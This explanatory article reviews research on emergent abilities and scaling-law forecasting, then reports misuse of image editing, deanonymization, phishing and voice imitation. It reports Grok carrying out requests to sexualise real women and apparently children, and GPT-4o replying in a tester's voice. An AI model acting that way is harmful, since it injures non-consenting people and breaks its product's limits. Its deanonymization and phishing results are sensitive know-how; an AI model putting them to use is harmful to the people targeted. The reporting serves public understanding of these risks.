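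If this explanation is right, a long list of emergent abilities reduces to a few general ones. But Pan and colleagues showed, in tests with arbitrary labels, that in-context learning also depends on model size. The explanation counts against the idea that each new skill arrives separately, but it doesn't explain why larger models are better at using examples. It also makes little practical difference to a user who gets the right answer only from the larger model.

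### The falling size of capable models

Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that the same ability can appear at different scales in different models. They cited 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near chance, but a version of PaLM with 62 billion did better, with slightly less training compute than GPT-3. They thought better data might be one reason. Similarly, instruction tuning at first seemed to help only models with about 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers soon got it to work with 11 billion.

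Smaller models continued to match or beat larger ones. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text. A year later, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched its Llama 2 with 70 billion. The small models that summarised news well in 2025 fit the same pattern.

A smaller model does not always take less computation to train. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the Llama 3 model and its much larger predecessor took about the same amount, because Meta trained the smaller one on far more text. But a model with 8 billion parameters is much cheaper to run and retrain than one with 70 billion, which makes its abilities available to many more people.

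*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compiles scores for about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026, most of them modified versions of open-weight models. It estimates a curve showing, for each amount of pretraining compute, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. It fits this curve to models from one period and checks it against models from the next, between mid-2024 and early 2025. On four of six tests, covering subjects such as graduate-level science and multi-step reasoning, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the expected 98%. On hard maths problems, the best scores at a given amount of compute kept rising.

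The compute needed to reach a given score has fallen much more for maths than for several other skills. Post-training probably explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that models fresh from pretraining were already close to the best attainable scores on a knowledge test, but well below them on maths and on following instructions. Their compute figures also cover only pretraining, so some of the progress in maths may have come from extra computation afterwards.

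### Which claims about scale hold up

A statement such as "this ability emerges at 13 billion parameters" describes one family of models, trained on particular data and tested in a particular way. Later models may gain the ability at a smaller size. Even within a family, the outcome can depend on chance, as *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports for models of the same size that start training from different random numbers.

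Some tasks do require a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty without enough layers. Changing the scoring rule cannot remove that limit. But the limit applies to computation inside the network, and a model may be able to do some of the work in its written output instead. In one of Wei's cases, fine-tuning LaMDA models to write out their working for eight-digit addition helped models with as few as 40 million parameters.

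For abilities that people use, the evidence suggests only that some remain out of reach until a model predicts text well enough, and Du's results on the two exams are difficult to attribute to scoring alone. Others develop gradually and look sudden only because tests give no credit for partial answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still be called "emergent" if it jumps under one measure and rises smoothly under another. Under Wei's definition, that depends on what counts as having the ability. If it means getting whole sums right, a model can lack the ability even while it gets more individual digits right.

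*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks on which performance improves steadily with scale, others on which it levels off and some on which it gets worse. Truthfulness has both improved and worsened with scale. In one test, larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common human falsehoods. But on a multiple-choice version of that test, the 280-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Gopher scored well above chance after smaller versions had failed.

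## Why abilities can arrive suddenly, and how well they can be forecast

A chart of ability against model size usually shows one model at each size, because training several would cost too much. But models with the same design, size and training data can still have different abilities, because training involves chance. Software fills a new network with random numbers and shuffles the training data, and a number called the *seed* determines both.

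In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As size increased, the share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs, but the most common score jumped from low to high.

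Steadily rising odds of success can look like a sudden jump. Suppose, as an invented example, that training runs at four increasing sizes succeed 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. Someone who trains one model at each size has a 71% chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes after it. The first success may come at the second, third or fourth size, by chance. About a quarter of the time, a larger model will fail after a smaller one has succeeded, and the ability will seem to have disappeared.

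The addition task did have a real threshold. Highly successful runs appeared only once the models had at least three layers or, in the tests that varied width, at least two attention heads per layer. But the most common score jumped at a larger size, so a researcher with one run per size could easily overestimate how large a model has to be to succeed.

In a counting task, the average score fell for a while as the models got wider, then rose again. The average among successful runs kept rising, so the dip came from a lower chance of success.

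Zhao and colleagues also scored the addition models by their loss on the worst token of each answer, a measure with no pass/fail threshold. The two groups remained, so scoring rules don't explain them.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so the team partly retrained models from Qwen2.5, an open-weight family. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the models further on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 10% of the text, some of the models with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero because they failed to give a valid multiple-choice answer, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around 25% or higher. These results are better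 evidence about how models relearn an answer format than about how they gain knowledge, and they may not hold for models trained from scratch.

Larger models can also learn the wrong rule more consistently. In a grammar experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the wrong one moves the first auxiliary. The wrong rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On sentences where the two rules give different questions, most three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

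### What changes inside the model

An ability can also appear suddenly during a single training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues investigated why in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. They studied ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the prompt contained a string that started with 1 and ended with 9, followed by the same string without its last token. The model had to predict the missing 9.

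All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from seed to seed. In each case the probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. These copies were 1,000 steps apart for most of training.

A transformer moves information between tokens through *attention heads*. At each position, a head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, and gathers information from them in proportion to the weights. Repeating a string takes two kinds of head. Suppose the prompt is "red cup blue hat red":

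1. A *previous-token head* looks one place back from each token. At "cup", it records that "red" came just before.
2. At the final "red", a *copying head*, also called an induction head, looks for a position with a record that "red" came before it. It finds "cup" and makes "cup" a more likely next token.

The procedure needs no knowledge of what the words mean, so it can work on strings that were never in the training data.

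To test whether such heads caused the jump, the researchers compared two saved copies of a model, the last that failed and the first that succeeded. They ran the prompt through the successful copy and recorded each head's attention weights. They then put these into the failing copy, one head at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Replacing the weights in the 16 most effective heads together gave the failing copy most of the improvement. Nothing else in that copy had changed, so it could already use the right information once its attention was on the right tokens.

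The team found similar jumps when models had to finish a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, or predict which of two people's names came next in a sentence. But each experiment used a single prompt, and the jump came at different times for different prompts of the same kind, so a score averaged over many prompts would probably rise less suddenly.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had already described a similar abrupt change during training. It did not coincide with any change in the training settings, and it also occurred with a different dataset. In a test on the first paragraph of Harry Potter, a model was worse after the change at predicting tokens that broke an earlier pattern, which is the kind of mistake copying would cause.

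An artificial task helps explain why a model can take so long to find the right attention pattern and then learn it all at once. Baherwani and colleagues gave a one-layer transformer 16 random bits and trained it to predict 16 more. Each new bit depended on three of the original bits, always in the same positions. It was 1 if an odd number of those three were 1, and 0 otherwise. A model that uses only two of the three is right half the time, no better than guessing. There are 560 ways to choose three positions from 16, and the loss gives little sign of which choices are nearly correct.

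The loss on each new bit stayed flat for a long time and then dropped. In the case the team examined closely, two attention heads had begun to attend to the right positions at the same moment. With eight relevant positions per bit, there are 12,870 possible choices of positions, and an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers artificially raised the attention scores for the right positions, the model learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

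Models with more heads did better on this task, and the researchers suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently. If each head had a 5% chance of finding one in a given time (an invented figure), at least one head would succeed 34% of the time in a model with 8 heads and 81% of the time in a model with 32. Adding layers did not help, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed completely.

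Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time a simplified transformer takes to form a copying head grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length of the text would make it take about four times as long.

Since copying depends on a previous-token head, the formation of that head can be an early warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The order in which they formed previous-token heads almost exactly matched the order in which they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning came 975 steps ahead, about 15% of training. This method works only after training has begun, and researchers must already know which part of the network to watch.

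### Forecasting from models that score zero

Developers would rather know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. For this they use a *scaling law*, a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its size, data or training compute. A common formula for loss is

loss = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from small models, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. Even this takes care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the formula to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. They saw no pattern after trying four combinations of training settings at each size, and got an accurate law only after trying 256.

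Test scores are harder to forecast, particularly if the small models score zero. If accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases, one possible curve rises from 0.03% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 98% at 10²³, while another rises from practically zero to 0.03% over the same range. On a test with 100 questions, a small model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP would almost certainly score zero under either curve, so its score couldn't be used to tell which forecast is right.

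Even scores above zero may not follow a usable trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results for 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

Small choices in the set-up could change the pattern. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but improved smoothly in another's, which used more answer options among other differences. Measuring loss on program code instead of web text changed which of two training datasets looked better for CoQA. The 39% figure comes from one earlier project, so it may not hold for other collections of tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho think better methods may make forecasts more reliable.

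*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* describes a further complication with multiple-choice tests. As a model grows, it can give more probability to the right answer and still choose a wrong one, if the wrong answer's probability rises faster. Forecasters therefore have to predict the probabilities of both right and wrong answers.

One solution is to measure very low success rates more precisely. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu et al. (2024) let models try each problem until they solved it. Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, the team forecast how well it would write code, with a deviation of 0.05%. But a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs about 10,000 attempts per problem, so this method can require a lot of computation.

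Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, instead trained small models on examples of the task. As in the practice experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, this made the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples moved the threshold further. They described the pattern with two formulas:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

E = k × (log D)ᵅ + C

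Here the score stays at its starting level, B, until the model's pretraining loss falls below the threshold E, and then rises linearly as the loss falls further. D is now the number of task examples used in the extra training, and A, B, C, k and α are fitted constants. To forecast when an ordinary model will gain the ability, researchers set D to the few examples that would fit in its prompt.

The team fitted the formulas to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four tests, the forecast loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. On MMLU and the GSM8K maths problems, they could forecast from models trained with about a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared, while tests of common sense and grammar required about half.

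Forecasting from models with a quarter of the compute gives little advance warning. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's performance from models with a thousandth of the compute, but for abilities that the smaller models already showed. They also tried a hard programming test on which the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 billion to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction because LLaMA 2 has no version that large. The predicted threshold was only 0.15 units of loss beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, so an error of 0.1 units could change the predicted size substantially.

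It is also unclear whether the extra training teaches the ability or only reveals one the model already had. *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* extends the method to SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, using models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters.

### Hinted scaling laws

A student who can't solve a problem alone may still be able to finish a half-written solution. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues applied this idea to small models, giving them varying amounts of help to distinguish between models with no measurable score on the original test.

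They tried three kinds of hint. One shows the model the beginning of a correct solution, and another shows the whole solution with some of the words blanked out. The third, *logit mixing*, combines the model's preferences for each next token with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. In each case a number, H, sets the amount of help, and H = 0 is the ordinary test. The team then fitted one formula to all the scores:

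accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a standard S-shaped curve. F is the lowest score the formula allows, L and A are the lower and upper ends of the curve, and the β values determine its position and steepness. Because the formula adds C and H, a given amount of help has the same effect as a certain increase in compute.

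Suppose that F and L are 0, A is 1, and the three β values are 2, 10 and −47 (all invented). The formula then gives these scores:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Hint level | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0 | 0.01% |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.8 | 27% |
| 10²⁰ | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.6 | 27% |
| 10²³ | 0 | 27% |

Both small models score almost nothing without help. With hints, ten times as much compute makes up for 0.2 less help. Removing the remaining 0.6 should therefore take another thousandfold increase in compute, which gives the forecast in the last row.

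The team's main test used Delphi, an open family of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, every model below 10²² FLOP solved 0.5% to 2% of the GSM8K maths problems, while the largest solved 25.9%. Using logit mixing and only models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, the researchers forecast the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points. The forecast from an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and 12 points too low when they added models with up to 10²² FLOP.

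They also tested families of post-trained models on competition maths and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Across these and Delphi, the median error fell from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In one case, an ordinary law fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score close to 100%. It actually scored 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

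The choice of random seed also affected these forecasts. The mean error on Delphi was 3.3 points when the team averaged several seeds at most levels of compute, but 10.2 points when it used only the original seed at each level. A developer who wants a good forecast may therefore have to train several small models at each size. If large models also split into groups that succeed and fail, even the best forecast for a single expensive run could only give a probability of success.

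The kind of hint also matters. Giving models the answers to a random half of the questions would raise their scores, but every model that can't solve any by itself would score 50%, so the scores wouldn't show which was closest to succeeding. Even sensible hints can mislead. On Delphi, forecasts from partial solutions and from blanked-out ones had large errors in opposite directions when the target had more than ten times the compute. Logit mixing did better, but it needs a suitable stronger model, which may not exist when forecasting the most advanced model.

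All of these tests also used models that already existed, so the researchers could compare methods against known scores. Their main results excluded combinations of test and model family in which every model scored zero. A developer forecasting the next model's performance would not know whether it would be the first to succeed or fail like the others.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, forecast a model's performance without asking it to write solutions. They give it an expert's solution and measure, for instance, how highly it ranks each token the expert wrote. A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise the crucial steps. When the researchers used these measurements to predict scores later in training, at up to 18 times the compute, their forecasts had roughly half the error of other methods.

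### Abilities that nobody has thought to test

Each of these methods forecasts a score on an existing test. Snell and colleagues' method needs examples of the task to train on, and the methods based on hints and expert solutions need a correct solution to each problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect such tests to become harder to build as models improve, because few problems will have clear, verified solutions and still be unsolved by current models.

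Developers can forecast loss without choosing a task, but they can't tell from the forecast which abilities a model will gain. OpenAI could not have predicted the cat sketches from even a perfect forecast of DALL·E's loss. To forecast those, someone would have had to think of the task and collect examples before training the model.

Broad tests can narrow the gap. A developer that expects a large improvement in programming, for instance, can also write a test for software exploits. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest using hints in safety tests, though they have not tried it. They estimate that a single attempt at one realistic hacking test costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model, so a method that needs fewer attempts would save money. But developers can only write tests for harmful uses they think of, and users may later think of others.

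## How summarising, imitating and photo editing are misused

A model needs no special skill to be useful for some kinds of harm. Summarising, imitation and photo editing are everyday abilities, and people who misuse them ask for the same operations as everyone else:

| Ability | Ordinary use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | A doctor condenses a patient's notes | A stalker condenses a stranger's posts |
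| Imitating a style | A bank answers customers in its usual tone | A fraudster writes to them in the bank's tone |
| Imitating a voice | A patient who can no longer speak gets their old voice back | A caller poses as a relative in trouble |
| Editing a photo | A shopper tries on a swimsuit in a picture of herself | A classmate puts her in one to humiliate her |

Radford and colleagues described a system with many uses as one that estimates p(output | input, task). That expression has no term for whose data the input is, whether that person agreed, or what the output is for, yet these separate the two columns. Sometimes the purpose is clear from the request, since nobody has a good reason to ask for a child's school photo with the uniform replaced by a bikini. But the shopper and her classmate could upload the same photo with the same words for different purposes.

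### What OpenAI held back from GLIDE and DALL·E 2

In *GLIDE*, OpenAI's Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) presented a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to inpaint. A user could erase part of a photograph and type what should replace it, such as "a man wearing a white hat", and the model would match the lighting and add shadows. The researchers expected this to help people build complicated pictures one change at a time. They also warned that it let unskilled users make convincing edits quickly, so releasing the model without safeguards would make it much easier to produce disinformation and *deepfakes*, realistic fakes of real people or events.

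OpenAI kept that model private and released one with 300 million parameters. The team gathered several hundred million new images to train it and filtered out those containing people, along with some violent images and hate symbols. In adversarial tests, the small model never drew a recognisable human. But it could still inpaint, and the researchers left studying how that ability might be misused to later work.

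They also found that a second model could partly undo the filtering. CLIP is a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption, and OpenAI had trained it on unfiltered data. When CLIP steered the small model, the pair produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful images. CLIP did about as well with a generator that was already public, so the release probably gave misusers little they didn't already have.

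DALL·E 2, which OpenAI previewed in April 2022, made better pictures. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) said that as the technology matures, it leaves fewer signs that a picture is artificial. The paper said the risk should be judged by the training data, the guardrails, where the model is deployed and who has access. A separate risk document, discussed in Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*, mentioned harassment and doctored images of news events.

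OpenAI therefore removed violent and sexual images from the system's training data, as its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes, and at first admitted only selected users who had agreed to a content policy. It also rejected uploads containing realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, according to its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. The rule on faces stopped people from retouching their own family portraits as well as from faking pictures of their neighbours.

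Under these limits, OpenAI detected little misuse. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reported that users had made more than 3 million images by 18 May. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the system flagged 0.05% of them as possible violations and that human reviewers confirmed 30% of those. That is about 450 images, or one in nearly 7,000. The figure excludes any violations the system missed, and a hand-picked group of early users is unlikely to behave like the general public.

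OpenAI could restrict only its own product. According to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI acknowledged in its risk document that even a harmless preview might encourage others to invest in similar technology. Within months, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a comparable generator with open weights. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that Stable Diffusion made it almost effortless to produce sexual images of specific people for blackmail or harassment.

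In 2025 OpenAI relaxed some of its rules, replacing blanket restrictions on depicting public figures with an opt-out, as The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reported. But when it launched a new video generator later that year, it again restricted uploads showing photorealistic people, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*.

### The Grok images

Elon Musk's company xAI, which owned the social network X, took a much looser approach. In late December 2025, it released a feature that let people on X alter pictures by sending its chatbot, Grok, a short instruction, such as "put her in a bikini" (AFP, *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says*, 2026). Grok posted the results publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature soared. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized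 Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that day, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine.

Three organisations measured how much of Grok's output was sexual or revealing. One was the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. Another was The New York Times, where Conger and colleagues published their analysis. The third was a European nonprofit, which reported its results in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). They used different definitions and dates:

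| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000, at random | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 1 to 7 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of men, women or children | Sexualised images of women | People in minimal clothing |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3 million of 4.6 million | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | None given |

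The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's counts. The Center's sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, 101 of which appeared to show children. Scaling these up to about 4.6 million images gives estimates of 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 that appear to show children. If the sample was random, the 95% margin of error is about 30,000 for the first estimate and 4,500 for the second, so the number of images appearing to show children could easily be 19,000 or 28,000.

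The Center's definition of a sexualized image matters more than the sampling error. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, images showing sexual fluids, and images of people in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing". This definition would include Musk's own bikini picture. The Center did not look at the prompts, so its figures don't separate altered photos of real people from pictures Grok made from text alone, and they can't show who had consented. It also used AI to help classify the images, although a spokesperson described the sample to South West Londoner as "manually reviewed". It could judge people's ages only from their appearance.

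In another respect the estimate is too low, because it covers only images that Grok posted publicly on X (MLex, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days*, 2026). People could also make images privately on Grok's app and website.

Data from AI Forensics provides some of the missing evidence about consent. The organisation collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images and found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to someone else's post. This suggests that people were mostly not editing their own photos, though a reply can ask for something harmless. Women complained publicly that they had not given permission, and the Center's examples included a girl's "before-school selfie" that a user had edited to show her in a bikini.

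Simple requests worked, so users did not have to trick the model. Grok's acceptable use policy already prohibited sexualising children (Bloomberg Government, *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal*, 2 January 2026), but this evidently did not stop Grok from carrying out such requests.

By 9 January, X had limited Grok's image generation to paying users. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that on 14 January X announced Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 or 14 January. The paywall and new filters may both have contributed, but the drop shows that the company could greatly reduce the problem within days.

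Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests on X to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the app and website still made sexual content. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images in the Center's sample that appeared to show children were still public on X. NCOSE (2026), an American campaign group, reports that NBC News found dozens of new sexual images and videos of real people on X in the spring. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED found explicit fakes of famous women made with Grok's image generator months after the company's pledge. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January, several other governments opened investigations, and the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

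People were already altering photos in this way before Grok. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok added a free and very simple tool on a social network where the victims' photos were already posted and the results had an audience.

Other companies offer similar editing with tighter controls. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes an editor that can change a picture's setting, style or composition while keeping more of its details than the previous version. OpenAI acknowledges that without safeguards, the editor's realism would allow more convincing deepfakes. Its software examines the uploaded picture and the prompt together, because either can look innocent alone, and then checks the result before showing it. When OpenAI tested the main model with prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual images,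 0.52% of the prompts produced such an image that would have reached the user. The test used a fixed set of prompts and automatic labels, so it doesn't measure how much abuse happens in practice.

### What ordinary posts give away

Most people who post under a false name leave small clues, such as a local bus route, a complaint about an exam or a favourite programming language. An investigator could always collect these clues, but it was seldom worth the effort. Language models make it easy, with much the same ability that lets them summarise a meeting.

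In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of real Reddit users and asked for personal traits that the users had not necessarily stated. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer up to 95% of the time. The model was 240 times as fast as human investigators, at about a hundredth of the cost. A survey, *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), reports that the test covered 520 profiles and eight traits, including age, occupation, income and birthplace, and that GPT-4 scored 84.6%.

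People had labelled the profiles by hand, so the score partly measures agreement with human readers. It also averages over traits of very different difficulty, since a random guess at someone's sex is right about half the time and a random guess at their birthplace almost never is. The survey points out that humans can make the same guesses more slowly, but that slowness had protected most people. Staab and colleagues also found that removing identifying details from the text with standard anonymisation tools did not prevent the guesses.

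*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could go beyond inferring details such as age and city and identify the person. For ethical reasons, the researchers mostly used accounts whose owners had published their identity, and they removed names, links and other direct identifiers before the test. In other tests, they split one person's posts into two profiles and had the system match them. They measured *recall*, the share of people the system correctly identified, and *precision*, the share of its answers that were correct, not counting cases where it declined to answer.

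| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Naming 338 Hacker News users by searching the web | 67% | 90% |
| Naming 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews | 27% | 82% |
| Matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 45% | 99% |
| Matching Reddit users' older and newer comments | About a third | 99% |
| Matching film fans across Reddit communities | 2.8% | 99% |

The web searches cost between $1 and $4 per person. In the LinkedIn test, an older matching method that did not use language models found 0.1% of the accounts at the same precision. Searching for similar profiles found 4.4%, and having a model reason about the best candidates raised this to 45%. So the improvement came largely from a language model's general ability to judge whether two descriptions fit the same person.

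The low score for film fans shows that the system's ability to match profiles depends heavily on what people reveal. It was given only the films each user had discussed and the user's opinions of them. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both profiles, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The scientists are the most realistic case because their interviews came from a dataset that Anthropic had partly redacted to protect them before releasing it. The system named nine of them correctly, as far as the researchers could verify by hand, and gave two names that appeared to be wrong. It declined to answer for the other 22.

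Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their account to LinkedIn are easier to identify than people who try to hide, but argue that precision is the more dependable figure. However, precision also depends on how many targets have a match to find, and in the LinkedIn test all of them did. If 1,000 people have an account in the pool and the system names 451 correctly and 5 wrongly, its precision is 99%. If 9,000 people with no account there are added and the system wrongly matches 0.5% of them, that makes 45 more errors and precision falls to 90%. One match in ten would then name the wrong person, which is itself dangerous if the user is a stalker or a secret police force.

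The same steps also help moderators link a banned harasser's new account to the old one, and help historians work out who wrote an unsigned letter. A system that refused to compare two writers would be less useful to both groups.

Some evidence suggests that governments want such tools. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a social media monitoring tool. According to that material, the tool looked for posts about protests in Western countries and sent reports to the Chinese authorities, though OpenAI could not confirm this. The tool seemed to run on Meta's Llama, an open-weight model, so banning the ChatGPT accounts would not have disabled it.

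### Imitating writers, artists and voices

A model that can make any text sound warm, official or urgent is a great help to someone writing in a second language. It can also remove clumsy wording, one of the best-known signs of a fraudulent email. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers, divided into four groups. Among those who received generic phishing emails, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to each person, and also 54% for emails that an AI system had researched and written. When a person checked the AI's work, the rate was 56%.

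Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment cannot show which of the three tailored approaches works best. But it suggests that a model could match an expert at a task that used to take time for every victim. A click also may not lead to theft, because the victim may still notice the fraud or the bank may stop the payment.

In May 2024, OpenAI described five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models to write or translate comments and articles. It found no sign that the models had helped the campaigns reach many more people. Producing text was probably not the campaigns' main difficulty, since they still needed real people to read and share it. Better writing may matter more in phishing, where an email can succeed with a single reader.

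Imitating an artist raises a different problem, because the model copies a style rather than a fact about a person. Nichol and colleagues noted in 2021 that GLIDE could draw in the style of a particular artist. After Stable Diffusion came out the next year, the Polish fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski became one of the names that users typed most often. One site that collected prompts had about 93,000 containing his name, compared with about 2,000 or fewer for Picasso. Rutkowski worried that searches for his name would soon turn up mostly pictures he had not made.

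Artists have always learned by imitating one another, and an illustrator may want a model to copy her own style to try out ideas. The complaint is that a living artist has to compete with unlimited free imitations from a model that may have learned from the artist's work without consent. The income artists have lost this way is harder to establish than the number of prompts requesting their styles.

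OpenAI's image tools began refusing requests for a living artist's style, but the company's 2025 rules let them imitate the style of a studio such as Pixar or Studio Ghibli. This distinction is easier to enforce than to justify, because living artists work at both studios. A user can also describe an artist's brushwork, colours and subjects without naming the artist.

A voice identifies a person much more directly, and a model can copy one without being asked. OpenAI reported in August 2024 that during testing, GPT-4o, a model that listens and talks, had on rare occasions replied in a voice like the user's. In one recording, it called out "No!" and then continued in an imitation of the tester's voice. The product was meant to use only a few preset voices.

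A likely explanation is that a model trained to continue audio learns what both sides of a conversation sound like. A language model with no post-training can write the user's next question after its own answer, and in a spoken conversation that question would be in the user's voice. Voicebox also inferred a speaker's voice from the surrounding audio, but its developers had trained it to fill gaps that way.

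OpenAI's solution was a second program that compares the model's speech with the chosen preset voice and ends the conversation if they differ. In the company's internal tests, it caught every meaningful deviation. This check works because OpenAI knows which voices the product may use. But a service that restores lost voices has to accept whatever recording a customer uploads, and it can't tell from the sound alone whether the speaker agreed to have their voice copied.

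## Hacking and scientific skills that grew out of general training

Unlike writing a convincing fake email, breaking into well-made software or growing a virus in a laboratory takes special training. The shortage of people who can do either has helped protect everyone else. General-purpose models have begun to learn some of these skills, partly from training meant for other purposes.

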